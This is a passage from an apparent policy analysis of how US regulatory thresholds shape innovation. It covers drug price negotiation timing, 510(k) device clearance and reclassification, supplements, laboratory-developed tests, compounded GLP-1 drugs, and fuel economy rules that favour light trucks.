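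The price clock could push cancer research both toward early disease and away from it. In the patent example, the pill with the 3-year trial had 17 years of patent left, and the one with the 18-year trial had 7. A nine-year clock could reduce the first pill's earnings but not the second's, which would narrow the advantage of a short trial. But the clock starts at a drug's first approval, which companies often win in late-stage cancer before testing the drug in earlier disease. A long second trial could use up most of the nine years, so a company might decide against it.

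Researchers at the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a policy research group supported by drug companies, compared these later trials for small-molecule cancer drugs with those for biologics. They found nearly five fewer small-molecule trials a month than the trend in biologics would predict, according to Becaris Publishing. As in the earlier example of two types of medical device, any money that companies moved from pills to biologics counts twice in this comparison. Such a shift would still be evidence of redirection, but the comparison would overstate the loss of research.

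The largest claims concern investment. Vital Transformation's *New Research Reveals the Devastating Impact* (2025), a press release from a consultancy, reports that total investment in small-molecule drugs by companies worth less than $2 billion fell 68 percent after the law's introduction. For diseases that mainly affect Medicare patients, it reports a 74 percent fall in the median size of investments. Because one figure measures a total and the other a median, they don't show that investment fell more for the drugs most exposed to Medicare prices. A larger fall for those drugs would suggest that the law was the cause.

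Overall investment in biotechnology also fell after a peak in 2021, as interest rates rose. Defenders of such figures reply that a downturn would have hurt biologics too, and that only small molecules show a clear decline. But this doesn't prove that the two categories differ, because the result for biologics is inconclusive. Proving a difference requires testing it directly, as the NPC study did for trials.

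Charles River Associates, also a consulting firm, found that small molecules made up 70 percent of the drugs with negotiated prices for 2026 and would probably make up 93 percent for 2027. These shares show which type of drug the rule affects first, but not whether investors responded. An opinion article, BioSpace's *Fixing the IRA's Pill Penalty Is Critical to Supporting Small Molecule Innovation*, favours changing the law but acknowledges a debate over whether the difference between the clocks matters. Consultancies usually do this kind of work for a client, and drug companies would gain from a longer clock, so independent replication would be very useful. It is also too early to see whether fewer pills will reach patients, since drugs take many years to develop.

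The clocks for pills and biologics have not changed. Congress amended the programme in July 2025, as the Federal Register's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program and Medicare Prescription Drug Benefit Program* (2026) records, but the main effect was to exempt more drugs for rare diseases. The EPIC Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in February 2025 and supported by the think tank ITIF, would give pills the same 13 years as biologics, but there was no sign by early December 2026 that it had passed. In November 2026, the agency that runs Medicare wrote the existing negotiation framework into regulation (Kansteiner, 2026, *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*). It then set 2028 prices for 13 more drugs (Gardner, 2026, *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*).

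*5 pharma policy fights to watch in the next Congress* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists expanding price negotiation to more drugs among the possible priorities of the Democratic majority that takes over in January 2027. If Congress expands the programme without changing when pills and biologics become eligible, more companies will have a reason to choose a biologic over a pill.

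## The 510(k) pathway and incremental medical devices

The cost of getting a medical device through regulatory review in the United States depends largely on whether the device resembles one already on sale. If it does, the company can file a 510(k) instead of seeking premarket approval, and usually does not need to run a clinical trial.

### Device classes and routes to market

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 extended the FDA's oversight to devices and set up three classes by risk. Rogers gives the share of device types in each:

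| Class | Risk | Share of types | What the maker usually files | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | 41% | Registration of its facility | Tongue depressors, hospital beds |
| II | Moderate | 56% | A 510(k) | Daily-wear contact lenses, spinal fusion devices |
| III | High, or poorly understood | 2% | An application for premarket approval | Extended-wear contact lenses |

An application for premarket approval must show, generally with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective in its own right. In *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, Rising and Moscovitch (2015) examined 27 devices for unmet medical needs that received approval between January 2006 and August 2013. The main trials lasted a median of three years, and the longest took about seven.

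A 510(k) instead compares the new device with a predicate, an earlier, legally marketed device with the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once the FDA clears the new device, it can serve as a predicate for later ones.

A new type of device with no predicate falls into Class III automatically, however simple it is. Since 1997 its maker has been able to request a De Novo classification instead, by showing that the risk is low or moderate and that safeguards such as testing standards and labelling can control it. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type in Class I or II. Later companies can then use the first device as their predicate, so the first company pays for evidence that helps its rivals.

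### The surveyed costs

Makower, Meer and Denend (2010) surveyed 204 device companies for *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, and researchers still use their cost figures. A 510(k) device cost an average of about $31 million from concept to clearance, including $24 million for activities linked to the FDA. A device that went through premarket approval cost $94 million, including $75 million linked to the FDA. Premarket approval took 54 months from a company's first contact with the agency, while a 510(k) took 31 months when the company had first discussed a clinical study with the FDA.

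These averages warrant caution. Trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists supported the survey, and its lead author ran a device company and worked for a venture capital firm. The survey was timed to inform reviews then under way at the FDA and the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health. Companies reported their own costs. The data cover only about a fifth of the public and venture-backed companies in the target group, and those with grievances had more reason to reply. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers verified the analysis, but the analysis doesn't correct for differences between companies that replied and those that didn't.

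Rogers describes the respondents as mostly early-stage firms, so a large company with many earlier 510(k)s probably spends much less than $24 million on a new one. Some of the money also paid for testing that companies would have done anyway. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that premarket approval costs much more than a 510(k) than it is for either dollar figure. European research has had a similar weakness. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until recently, the claim that regulatory delay there reduces innovation rested largely on companies' own reports.

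### How small steps add up

In the earlier worked example, a firm shrank its product to stay below a threshold of 10. With a 510(k), the equivalent of size is how much a new device differs from its predicate, and a company stays in the lighter category by keeping that difference small. Based on survey averages, FDA-related costs are about $51 million higher for a design too novel for a 510(k). A company will drop the novel feature unless it expects to earn at least that much from it.

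The 510(k) threshold moves because each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next. Suppose reviewers accept a device that differs from its predicate by up to 10 units on an invented scale. A company clears a device 8 units from an old one, and a rival then clears a device 8 units from that. After six steps, the newest device is 48 units from the original, but no company has had to apply for premarket approval and nobody has had to compare the two devices.

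Metal-on-metal hip implants are the best-known example. In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an implant from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy in which a large metal ball turns inside a metal cup. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, traced its ancestry through 95 devices, including dozens of different cups, back more than five decades to hips on sale before the 1976 law. DePuy did not have to test the new combination in a clinical trial.

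In some patients, the metal surfaces shed cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related model in August 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one of them. British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. These hips were nominally in Class III, but the FDA had let some older Class III types keep using 510(k)s until it ordered full applications. It did not issue that order for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

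The Institute of Medicine reviewed the 510(k) pathway at the FDA's request and published *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* in 2011. Its committee objected that a 510(k) review mostly establishes similarity to a predicate, and that many predicates had never been evaluated for safety and effectiveness. It recommended replacing the 510(k) with a new system that would follow devices before and after sale. The committee did not conclude that cleared devices were generally unsafe, and the FDA kept the 510(k).

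Defenders of the 510(k) point to the low rate of serious recalls. Makower and colleagues cite research by Ralph Hall, who found that 99.6 percent of devices cleared or approved between 2004 and 2009 had never had a recall in the FDA's most serious category. Hall presented this at an Institute of Medicine workshop in July 2010, a month before DePuy recalled its hip implants. A few years is a short time in which to judge an implant that should last for decades. Still, most 510(k) devices are not permanent implants, and the hips are an unusually bad case.

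The popularity of the 510(k) doesn't by itself show that regulation redirects innovation. In 2009 the FDA cleared about 3,000 devices this way and approved only 15 original premarket approval applications, but most engineering improves something that already exists. Even in Class III, companies have filed roughly 50 supplements (requests to change an approved device) for every original application since 2000. To show that the rule pushes companies toward small changes, a researcher needs a case where the cost of making larger ones differs between groups or changes over time.

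### The cost of being first

The earlier finding that pioneers spend 7.2 months longer in approval than followers comes from Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which compares high-risk devices approved between 1977 and 2007. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that this delay equals 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, which implies a head start of only three to four years.

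Much of the delay seems to come from not knowing what the application should contain. In a 2014 version of the study, Stern found that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent once the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how it would be evaluated. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. This fits the idea that the cost of going first deters small firms, though larger firms might also lead because they do more research.

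The estimate that the delay adds 7 percent to a pioneer's costs is weaker than the estimate of the delay itself. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the added cost at $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million, which matches the average from the 2010 survey. The 7 percent figure therefore seems to have the same problems as that survey, while the 7.2-month delay comes from FDA records.

All of these devices went through premarket approval, so the study measures the penalty for novelty within that pathway but not how many companies chose a 510(k) to avoid that penalty.

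### What happened when the FDA lightened the rules

Rogers comes closer to that question by following devices that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class. His December 2025 draft covers 12 types that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography systems. It also covers a larger set that the agency moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, such as ventilator tubing.

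He compares each type with three control groups: types with similar numbers beforehand, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified only later. For example, extended-wear contact lenses stayed in Class III and serve as a control for daily-wear ones. The table gives the results from the first comparison, which he prefers.

| Yearly outcome for each device type | Class III to II | Class II to I |
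|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 140% | Up 62%, not statistically significant |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | Up 315% | No data, since most makers need not file |
| New firms patenting | Up 164% | Up 72% |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |

The increases are large partly because activity started low. An average Class III type had about eight patents and one new device a year before the change, and gained about 12 patents and three devices. Submissions jumped at once, which suggests companies had finished products waiting, some already on sale in Europe. Patents rose gradually, as they would if companies had started new research. The patents filed after the change received about two to three times as many citations.

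After devices moved from Class III to Class II, new device submissions rose by about 850 percent among the firms with the least experience with FDA review and by about 50 percent among those with the most. This matches Stern's finding that constrained firms hold back from the most expensive routes.

The price result is the least settled. It covers 15 device types, with two years of data before the change. Rogers reports a 32 percent fall, but his estimate is −0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to about 27 percent. When he used medical coders instead of a language model to match devices to procedures, the estimate shrank to −0.14. The Cato Institute's summary of his February 2023 draft attributed a 40 percent fall in prices to the move from Class III to II, but Rogers no longer reports that result in the current draft.

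### Safety after the change

Rogers concludes that serious injuries did not consistently increase after devices moved from Class III to Class II. But his preferred comparison shows about three more reported hospitalizations a year for each device type, from a baseline of 0.25, and nearly one more death, though the result for deaths is only weakly significant. Some of the increase presumably reflects more patients using the devices, but Rogers could match only 3 of the 12 types to counts of medical procedures, too few to adjust for use. For each type, he roughly estimates about $11 million a year in added deaths and hospital stays, against $32 million in patent value.

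After the move from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalizations were 61 to 71 percent lower than he would otherwise expect. He attributes this to legal liability. In the 1990s, many courts let the maker of a cleared device use the clearance as a defence against injury lawsuits. A maker whose device moved to Class I lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most among large firms, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy. When the FDA moved more than 200 other device types to Class I in 2015, most of their makers already lacked the defence, and safety did not change.

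The 2015 comparison is a strong test, but the earlier changes are harder to interpret. In 1996, the year of the first reclassifications, the Supreme Court also weakened the defence for Class II devices generally, so some of the added liability may have come from its ruling rather than from reclassification.

Rogers also finds that the safety effect depends on a device type's age. His fitted line suggests that moving a type from Class III to Class II increases serious events as a share of injury reports only if the type has been in use for less than about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the cutoff is about 63 years. The 30-year figure rests on only 25 device types. Patenting rose most in the younger Class III types, so the types that gained the most innovation from lighter rules were also the riskiest to move.

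### New research or research moved from elsewhere

Rogers found no spillovers onto similar device types, but his estimate for patents is too imprecise to rule them out. After a device type moved from Class III to II, related types fell short of their controls by 2.4 patents a year, with a standard error of 1.6, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a shortfall of about 5.5 to a small gain. A shortfall of 2.4 in each of five related types would cancel the reclassified type's gain of 12 patents. The result for device submissions is firmer, because each related type fell short by only 0.06 a year while the reclassified type gained three.

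The test also can't detect money or engineers arriving from distant fields. Rogers sampled 20 companies that entered the spinal implant market after its 2008 reclassification and found that only one was a subsidiary of an existing firm, while most of the others were recent start-ups. So the entrants were mostly not old device makers under new names, but their investors might otherwise have backed something else.

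Strict rules had probably suppressed work on these devices more than they had pushed it into similar ones. The mix of work within each device type also changed. After the move from Class III to II, patents grew especially fast in catheter delivery systems and coatings, and after the move to Class I they grew fastest in connectors and modular parts. Work was redirected within device types, though Rogers doesn't compare the new mix with the one that larger, riskier inventions would have produced.

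All of these device types existed before 1997, and the FDA chose them because it judged their risks manageable, so the results can't show what would happen if the agency loosened the rules for a new kind of device.

### AI-enabled devices

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list passed 1,000 entries around the end of 2024, reached about 1,250 in July 2025 and passed 1,300 by the end of that year. About 97 percent of the devices went through the 510(k) pathway. Nearly all the rest went through De Novo classification, and only a handful through premarket approval.

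About three quarters of the devices are for radiology. The 510(k) pathway may have encouraged this, since image-analysis software has many predicates, but hospitals also store scans in a standard digital format that is convenient for training AI. Researchers have not separated the two explanations.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts from device rules certain programs that advise clinicians, as long as the program doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can review the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on which programs qualify. Developers now have more reason to build programs that read patients' written records instead of scans, but there seems to be no study of how many have done so.

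A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k), which gives AI developers a reason not to retrain a model even when retraining would improve it. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong, and it can then make those changes without filing again. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

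The plans make some incremental changes even cheaper. They favour improvements that a company can specify in advance, such as retraining on data from more hospitals, while a new intended use generally still requires a new application. The law also limits the plans' effect on chains of predicates. When another company uses a device with a plan as its predicate, it must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

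## Supplements, laboratory-developed tests and compounded drugs

The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, even under the light 510(k) process, but it does not review dietary supplements, tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, or drugs that a pharmacy mixes to order before they reach people. All three categories have grown large without premarket approval. The exemption isn't necessarily the reason, since people may have wanted more of these products or found them cheaper or easier to get than approved ones.

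### Dietary supplements

Until 1994 the FDA regulated supplements mostly as foods and evaluated the safety of new ingredients under food-additive law, according to FindLaw's *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act Summary*. The 1994 act exempted supplement ingredients from that law and defined supplements broadly enough to include vitamins, minerals, herbs and amino acids.

The act also reversed the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, but a supplement maker needs no approval and in many cases needn't even notify the FDA, as the agency's *Information for Consumers on Using Dietary Supplements* explains. To remove a supplement for safety reasons, the FDA has to show that it is unsafe. Ingredients not sold in supplements before October 1994 are a partial exception, because the maker generally has to send the FDA safety information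 75 days before launch.

The wording of a claim can determine whether a product is regulated as a supplement or a drug. A company may say that a capsule helps maintain cholesterol levels already within the normal range, as long as the label adds that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim. If the company says that the same capsule treats high cholesterol, the capsule legally becomes a drug and needs premarket approval. Rewording a claim costs much less than changing a product, but the company can't then advertise the capsule as a treatment.

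About 600 manufacturers sold some 4,000 supplements in 1994, and by about 2000 more than 29,000 were on sale, according to the National Academies' *Dietary Supplements* (2005). Scripps News' *How are dietary supplements regulated?* gives the FDA's latest count as more than 95,000. These counts are rough, since the National Academies also report an average of 1,000 new products a year, which would have added about 6,000 by 2000, not 25,000. Part of the early jump may come from different counting methods, or from existing products that became supplements under the act's broad definition.

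Demand was rising too. An opinion piece published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, defends the act and argues that consumer enthusiasm and lobbying helped the industry as much as the law did. According to the Natural Products Association, a trade body, the share of Americans taking supplements rose from 42 percent to about three quarters over the act's first 25 years, while the number of products rose from 4,000 to 80,000. Allowing for population growth, the number of users roughly doubled while the number of products rose twentyfold. Demand can explain the extra users, but cheap entry seems a better explanation for the increase in products per user. Another trade body, CHPA (2021), reports strong growth in botanicals, amino acids and fish oils, which had no legal protection before the act. That growth is also consistent with an effect of the law, but these are all before-and-after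 figures, and nobody seems to have compared supplements with a similar category whose rules stayed the same.

Some supplements have clear benefits. Folic acid, taken before and early in pregnancy, prevents serious defects of the brain and spine. But Geller and colleagues (2015, *New England Journal of Medicine*) estimated from hospital records that supplements send about 23,000 Americans to emergency departments each year. The FDA banned ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, only in 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks and strokes. It was the first supplement ingredient the agency had banned under the act.

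### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A hospital might create one for a rare genetic disease because no company sells a kit for it. A kit that a company sells to other laboratories is a medical device and normally needs FDA clearance or approval. A company with a new test can therefore avoid that requirement by having doctors send patients' samples to its own laboratory instead of selling kits.

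The FDA long held that the 1976 device law covered laboratory-developed tests, but generally chose not to enforce it against them. The agency that runs Medicare oversees the laboratories under a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which sets standards for staff and quality control. Inspectors under that law don't review each new test before patients receive it.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have ended this arrangement over four years. The FDA did this by rewording its definition of a diagnostic product so that it expressly covered tests made by laboratories. The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), a trade group, sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that the FDA had exceeded its authority (ACLA, *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*). The FDA did not appeal,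 and in September 2025 it restored the old text, according to *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from AABB, a blood-bank association that had opposed the rule.

The law firm Haynes Boone describes the result as a return to the status quo, in which the FDA lets laboratories use these tests without clearance or approval. But the exemption looks firmer than before, because under the court's reasoning the FDA would need new authority from Congress to end it and could no longer threaten to do so by changing its own policy. A company that builds its business around one laboratory therefore has less reason to fear a rule change.

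When the FDA wrote the rule, it estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered roughly 80,000 laboratory-developed tests. No comparable count exists from 1976, so even a before-and-after comparison is impossible. Much of the growth probably comes from cheaper DNA sequencing, which lets a laboratory add tests for new genes without buying a new kit for each. The exemption may have affected how developers sold tests more than whether they invented them.

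Opponents of the rule argued that laboratory-developed tests are a small part of medicine. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, ARUP Laboratories cited its own research with the University of Utah, in which FDA-authorised tests made up 93.9 percent of those ordered in 2021. That figure covers one academic hospital system and counts orders, so a routine blood test ordered thousands of times outweighs hundreds of rare genetic tests. It is therefore weak evidence about where new tests come from.

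There seems to be no study comparing the number or kind of new tests that developers create inside and outside FDA review. The 2024 rule produced no evidence on this, because the court struck it down five weeks before its first requirements would have taken effect. Researchers have compared accuracy, with mixed results. Kim and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Oncology*, examined nearly 7,000 results from quality checks on tests for three cancer genes and found that laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved kits were both more than 97 percent accurate. More than 60 percent of the laboratories with approved kits had modified the procedure, which in effect turned the kits into laboratory-developed tests. The record from early in the COVID-19 pandemic is worse. The FDA found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories for emergency authorisation of their COVID-19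 tests, though these laboratories were working in a hurry.

The main benefit is that patients can get tests no manufacturer would pay to take through the FDA. The American Hospital Association, an interested party, told MedTech Dive that device rules would probably make many hospital laboratories, particularly small ones, stop offering safe and effective tests. The court's decision means nobody will be able to check that prediction.

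### Compounded drugs and the 2012 outbreak

Pharmacists have long mixed, or compounded, drugs for patients with unusual needs, such as a child who can't swallow a pill. Section 503A of the federal drug law exempts this work from premarket approval and some labelling duties, as National Law Review's *Tiny Chains, Big Changes?* (2026) explains. To qualify, the pharmacy needs a prescription for each patient and may not regularly, or in inordinate amounts, make what is essentially a copy of a drug on the market.

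In 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, shipped steroid injections contaminated with fungus to clinics across the country. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 infections, many of them meningitis, and 64 deaths. The company had produced drugs on the scale of a manufacturer under the lighter rules for pharmacies.

Congress responded in 2013 by creating an intermediate category in section 503B. A compounder that registers as an outsourcing facility can make large batches without a prescription for each patient, but it must follow manufacturing standards, accept FDA inspections and report serious side effects. Its drugs still don't need premarket approval. The facility generally can't make a drug from bulk ingredients unless the FDA has listed the ingredient as clinically needed or the finished drug is in shortage.

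Inspections have continued to find serious problems. In a warning letter to ProRx, an outsourcing facility, the FDA (2026) describes deficiencies in how the company made sterile drugs. The FDA also notes that ProRx recalled semaglutide and tirzepatide injections in October 2025 because it couldn't assure their sterility.

### Compounded weight-loss drugs

Semaglutide (Novo Nordisk's Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound), known as GLP-1 drugs, imitate gut hormones that reduce appetite. When demand exceeded supply in 2022, the FDA put both on its shortage list, which let pharmacies and outsourcing facilities make compounded copies. The agency declared the shortage over for tirzepatide in December 2024 and for semaglutide in February 2025, and gave compounders short grace periods to stop. The review article *Beyond efficacy* describes the copies as much cheaper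 than the brands and lists inconsistent doses and concentrations among the clinical concerns.

Estimates of how many people take compounded GLP-1 drugs vary widely. Novo Nordisk put the number at 1 million in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*, while EMJ GOLD's *FDA steps up crackdown on compounded GLP-1s* gives about 1.5 million. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) implies some 5 million, or about 2 percent of adults. In its survey, 11 percent of adults were taking a GLP-1 drug for weight loss, and 18 percent of those took a compounded version. The survey covered 5,065 adults, so it probably included only about 100 compounded users.

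In Gallup's data, about as many current users had switched from a compounded drug to a brand as had switched the other way. Of every 100 users, about 7.3 had moved to a brand (11 percent of the 66 brand users) and about 6.5 had moved to a compounded version (36 percent of the 18 compounded users). Gallup compares the two percentages and concludes that patients are moving toward compounded drugs, but the brand group is much larger.

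Some clinics and medical spas still offered compounded GLP-1 drugs after the shortages ended. *Study Finds Some Medical Spas Still Selling Compounded Weight-Loss Drugs* (Pieters, 2026) reports that Michael DiStefano and colleagues at the University of Colorado posed as customers and found 75 such businesses in Oklahoma and West Virginia. Four of the 23 pharmacies that supplied them lacked licences for sterile compounding. DiStefano says the market "didn't shrink", but the researchers had no count from before the shortages ended, so they couldn't measure any change in its size. They didn't test the drugs.

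Of the 75 businesses, 56 percent offered versions with added B vitamins, according to HealthDay's *Compounded Ozempic, Zepbound Still Widely Available Despite End Of Drug Shortages* (2026). DiStefano suspects that some of these additions mainly serve to keep the drugs on the market, since there is little evidence that they help patients. This resembles the arrow makers' response to the tax on longer shafts, but here the altered product is a drug that patients inject.

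The legal test for a copy explains why pharmacies add vitamins to compounded semaglutide. According to National Law Review's *Not Joking Around* (2026), a pharmacy's product is "essentially a copy" if it has the same active ingredient as a marketed drug, a similar strength and the same route of administration, unless the prescriber documents a change that makes a significant difference for that patient. The FDA tolerates up to four prescriptions a month for a copy. In April 2026, it warned that it may also treat semaglutide with vitamin B12 as a copy.

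Price and easy access help to explain why patients stayed with compounded drugs. *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels, 2026) describes a 72-year-old woman who paid $250 a month for compounded tirzepatide instead of $399 for Lilly's own. Her doctor had refused to prescribe a GLP-1 drug, but a telehealth site arranged a prescription after a brief questionnaire. The shortage exemption made mass copying legal, but the shortage can't explain a market that lasted more than a year after supply recovered. Price, easy prescriptions and limited enforcement are the likelier reasons. Limited enforcement can also keep other unapproved products on sale, as it has with flavoured disposable vapes.

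By the end of May 2026, the FDA had received 990 reports of adverse events associated with compounded semaglutide and more than 730 with compounded tirzepatide. Some patients needed hospital care after measuring the wrong dose. The true number of adverse events is probably higher, because ordinary pharmacies don't have to report them. However, a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the event, and many of the reported events match known side effects of the approved versions. DiStefano says compounding has helped people who can't afford the brand-name drugs or whose insurance doesn't cover them.

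Regulators and companies became more aggressive in 2026. In February, the telehealth company Hims & Hers tried to market a compounded version of Novo's Wegovy pill but backed down under legal threats, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. That month the FDA sent warning letters to 30 companies. In April it proposed to keep semaglutide, tirzepatide and the older GLP-1 drug liraglutide off the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use, according to National Law Review's *FDA Proposal Would Leave Semaglutide, Tirzepatide, and Liraglutide Off 503B Bulks List*. Outsourcing facilities could still compound liraglutide because it was in shortage. In September, according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*, the agency warned a major compounding pharmacy about copying in "inordinate amounts".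 The dispute over access and safety continued in November, when *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) covered a debate at a health industry conference.

### Competition with approved products

An exempt product can discourage companies from seeking approval if it takes enough customers from an approved one. Suppose approval costs a company 80 and the approved product would earn 100. If exempt rivals take a quarter of the sales, the product earns 75, and the company is better off not applying.

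Supplements have the weakest effect of this kind, because their makers can't claim to treat a disease. The 1994 act also bars companies from selling a substance as a supplement if it was an approved drug, or the subject of substantial published drug trials, before anyone sold it as a supplement. Courts applied this clause to Cholestin, a red yeast rice product with the same active substance as the cholesterol drug lovastatin. The clause doesn't cover substances that were sold as supplements first, so a company that pays for trials of one may find that customers buy the untested capsule instead. Still, companies have won approval for prescription fish oil while supplement makers went on selling it, so some incentive to run trials remains.

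Laboratory-developed tests compete much more directly with regulated products, since a laboratory can offer its own version of a test that a kit maker paid to have cleared. Clearance may give a test little commercial advantage. Oncotype DX, which estimates the risk of breast cancer returning, went on sale in 2004 as a laboratory-developed test. It remained the leading test of its kind in the United States after a competitor, MammaPrint, obtained FDA clearance in 2007, though its three-year head start may explain that better than the exemption does. Approval is more attractive when it brings in revenue. Foundation Medicine won FDA approval for a broad cancer-gene test in 2017, and Medicare soon afterward agreed to cover FDA-approved tests of that kind for patients with advanced cancer.

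Compounders compete most directly, because their copies contain the approved drug's active ingredient and rely on its maker's trials. Novo Nordisk has repeatedly called compounding a barrier to its growth. But 66 percent of current users in Gallup's survey still get brand-name drugs, and there is no sign that Novo or Lilly has stopped developing new weight-loss drugs because of the copies. A drug with a smaller market might not survive the same loss of sales.

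The risk may be greater where no approved version exists. On October 28, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, said that it would not act against pharmacies that compound six unapproved peptides, short chains of amino acids that clinics promote for wellness. FDA scientists had urged caution, but an advisory committee narrowly backed all six. National Law Review's *Peptides* (2026) lists the conditions, one of which limits each product to a single active ingredient and so rules out adding a vitamin. The law firm Mintz argues in *FDA In Flux* (2026) that the policy weakens the incentive to run trials and seek approval. The American Medical Association wants the department to rescind the policy. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had argued in April that regulated access would draw buyers away from the black market.

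Approval would give a peptide's maker some protection, because pharmacies could no longer freely sell close copies, but the weight-loss drugs show that this protection is incomplete. Nobody has measured how far any of these exemptions reduces the number of companies seeking approval. The peptide policy allows a small test, because the committee considered a seventh peptide, emideltide, and did not recommend it. Researchers could check whether companies start fewer trials of the six recommended peptides than of emideltide, though a comparison with one substance could only be suggestive.

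## Fuel economy rules, light trucks and the rise of the SUV

Pharmacies that add vitamin B12 to semaglutide change the product slightly to keep it in a less strictly regulated category. US car makers have done much the same for decades, and their less strictly regulated category, light trucks, now covers most of the new vehicles Americans buy.

Congress created the fuel economy standards in 1975, after an oil crisis, when cars averaged about 13 miles per gallon (mpg), according to the Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump's rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026). Under the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme, a company must meet a target on average across the vehicles it sells, so it can sell an inefficient model if it also sells enough efficient ones. The average is calculated from fuel burned per mile, so a company that sells equal numbers of 20-mpg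 and 40-mpg cars averages 26.7 mpg, not 30.

Regulators calculate one fuel economy average for passenger cars and another for light trucks, a class that includes pickups, minivans and many SUVs. Congress set a car standard of 27.5 mpg for 1985, and the standard stayed at or near that level until 2010. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set the truck standard, which was 20.7 mpg from 1996 to 2004. At those levels, a light truck could burn about a third more fuel per mile than a car.

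### What makes a vehicle a light truck

A vehicle counts as a light truck if it can carry more than ten people, if its maker didn't build it primarily to carry people, or if it can drive off-road, according to National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026). A family vehicle can qualify in two main ways. It can have three rows of seats that fold flat or come out easily, as S&P Global explains. Or it can have either four-wheel drive or a loaded weight above 6,000 pounds, and meet four of five off-road specifications. Three of these are angles that determine how steep a slope or bump the vehicle can cross without scraping, and the other two are clearances under the body and the axles. The same crossover (an SUV built like a car) can therefore count as a passenger car with two-wheel drive and a light truck with four-wheel drive.

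For the 2005 model year, Subaru raised the ground clearance of its Outback, a station wagon based on an ordinary car, so that it would qualify as a light truck under the off-road criteria. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback, qualified because its rear seats could be removed to leave a flat cargo floor. The rules at the time did not also require a third row of seats.

Until model year 2011, CAFE standards did not cover vehicles with a gross weight rating above 8,500 pounds, which includes the vehicle's maximum load. The Hummer H2 and the Ford Excursion, two of the largest SUVs of their time, were both exempt. Makers of very large SUVs therefore had a reason to make them heavier or rate them for heavier loads. Since model year 2011, the standards have covered passenger vehicles up to 10,000 pounds.

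### Why footprint standards reward larger vehicles

The early standards gave every company the same target for cars, and companies could meet it by building smaller cars. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) says that the loss of size and weight put the occupants of small vehicles at greater risk in crashes. The agency responded by tying each vehicle's target to its footprint, the area of the rectangle between its four wheels. It did this first for light trucks and then, at the start of the 2010s, for cars.

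Fuel economy targets fell steeply as cars got larger. Under the car targets once planned for 2025, the smallest cars would have needed nearly 62 mpg and the largest only 46, according to *Four proposals to improve the design of fuel economy standards*. The target fell between footprints of about 41 and 56 square feet, so each extra square foot lowered it by roughly 1 mpg. If falling short by 1 mpg cost a company $100 per car, moving the wheels far enough apart to add a square foot would save it nearly $100 per car, before counting any effect of the extra size on the car's actual fuel economy.

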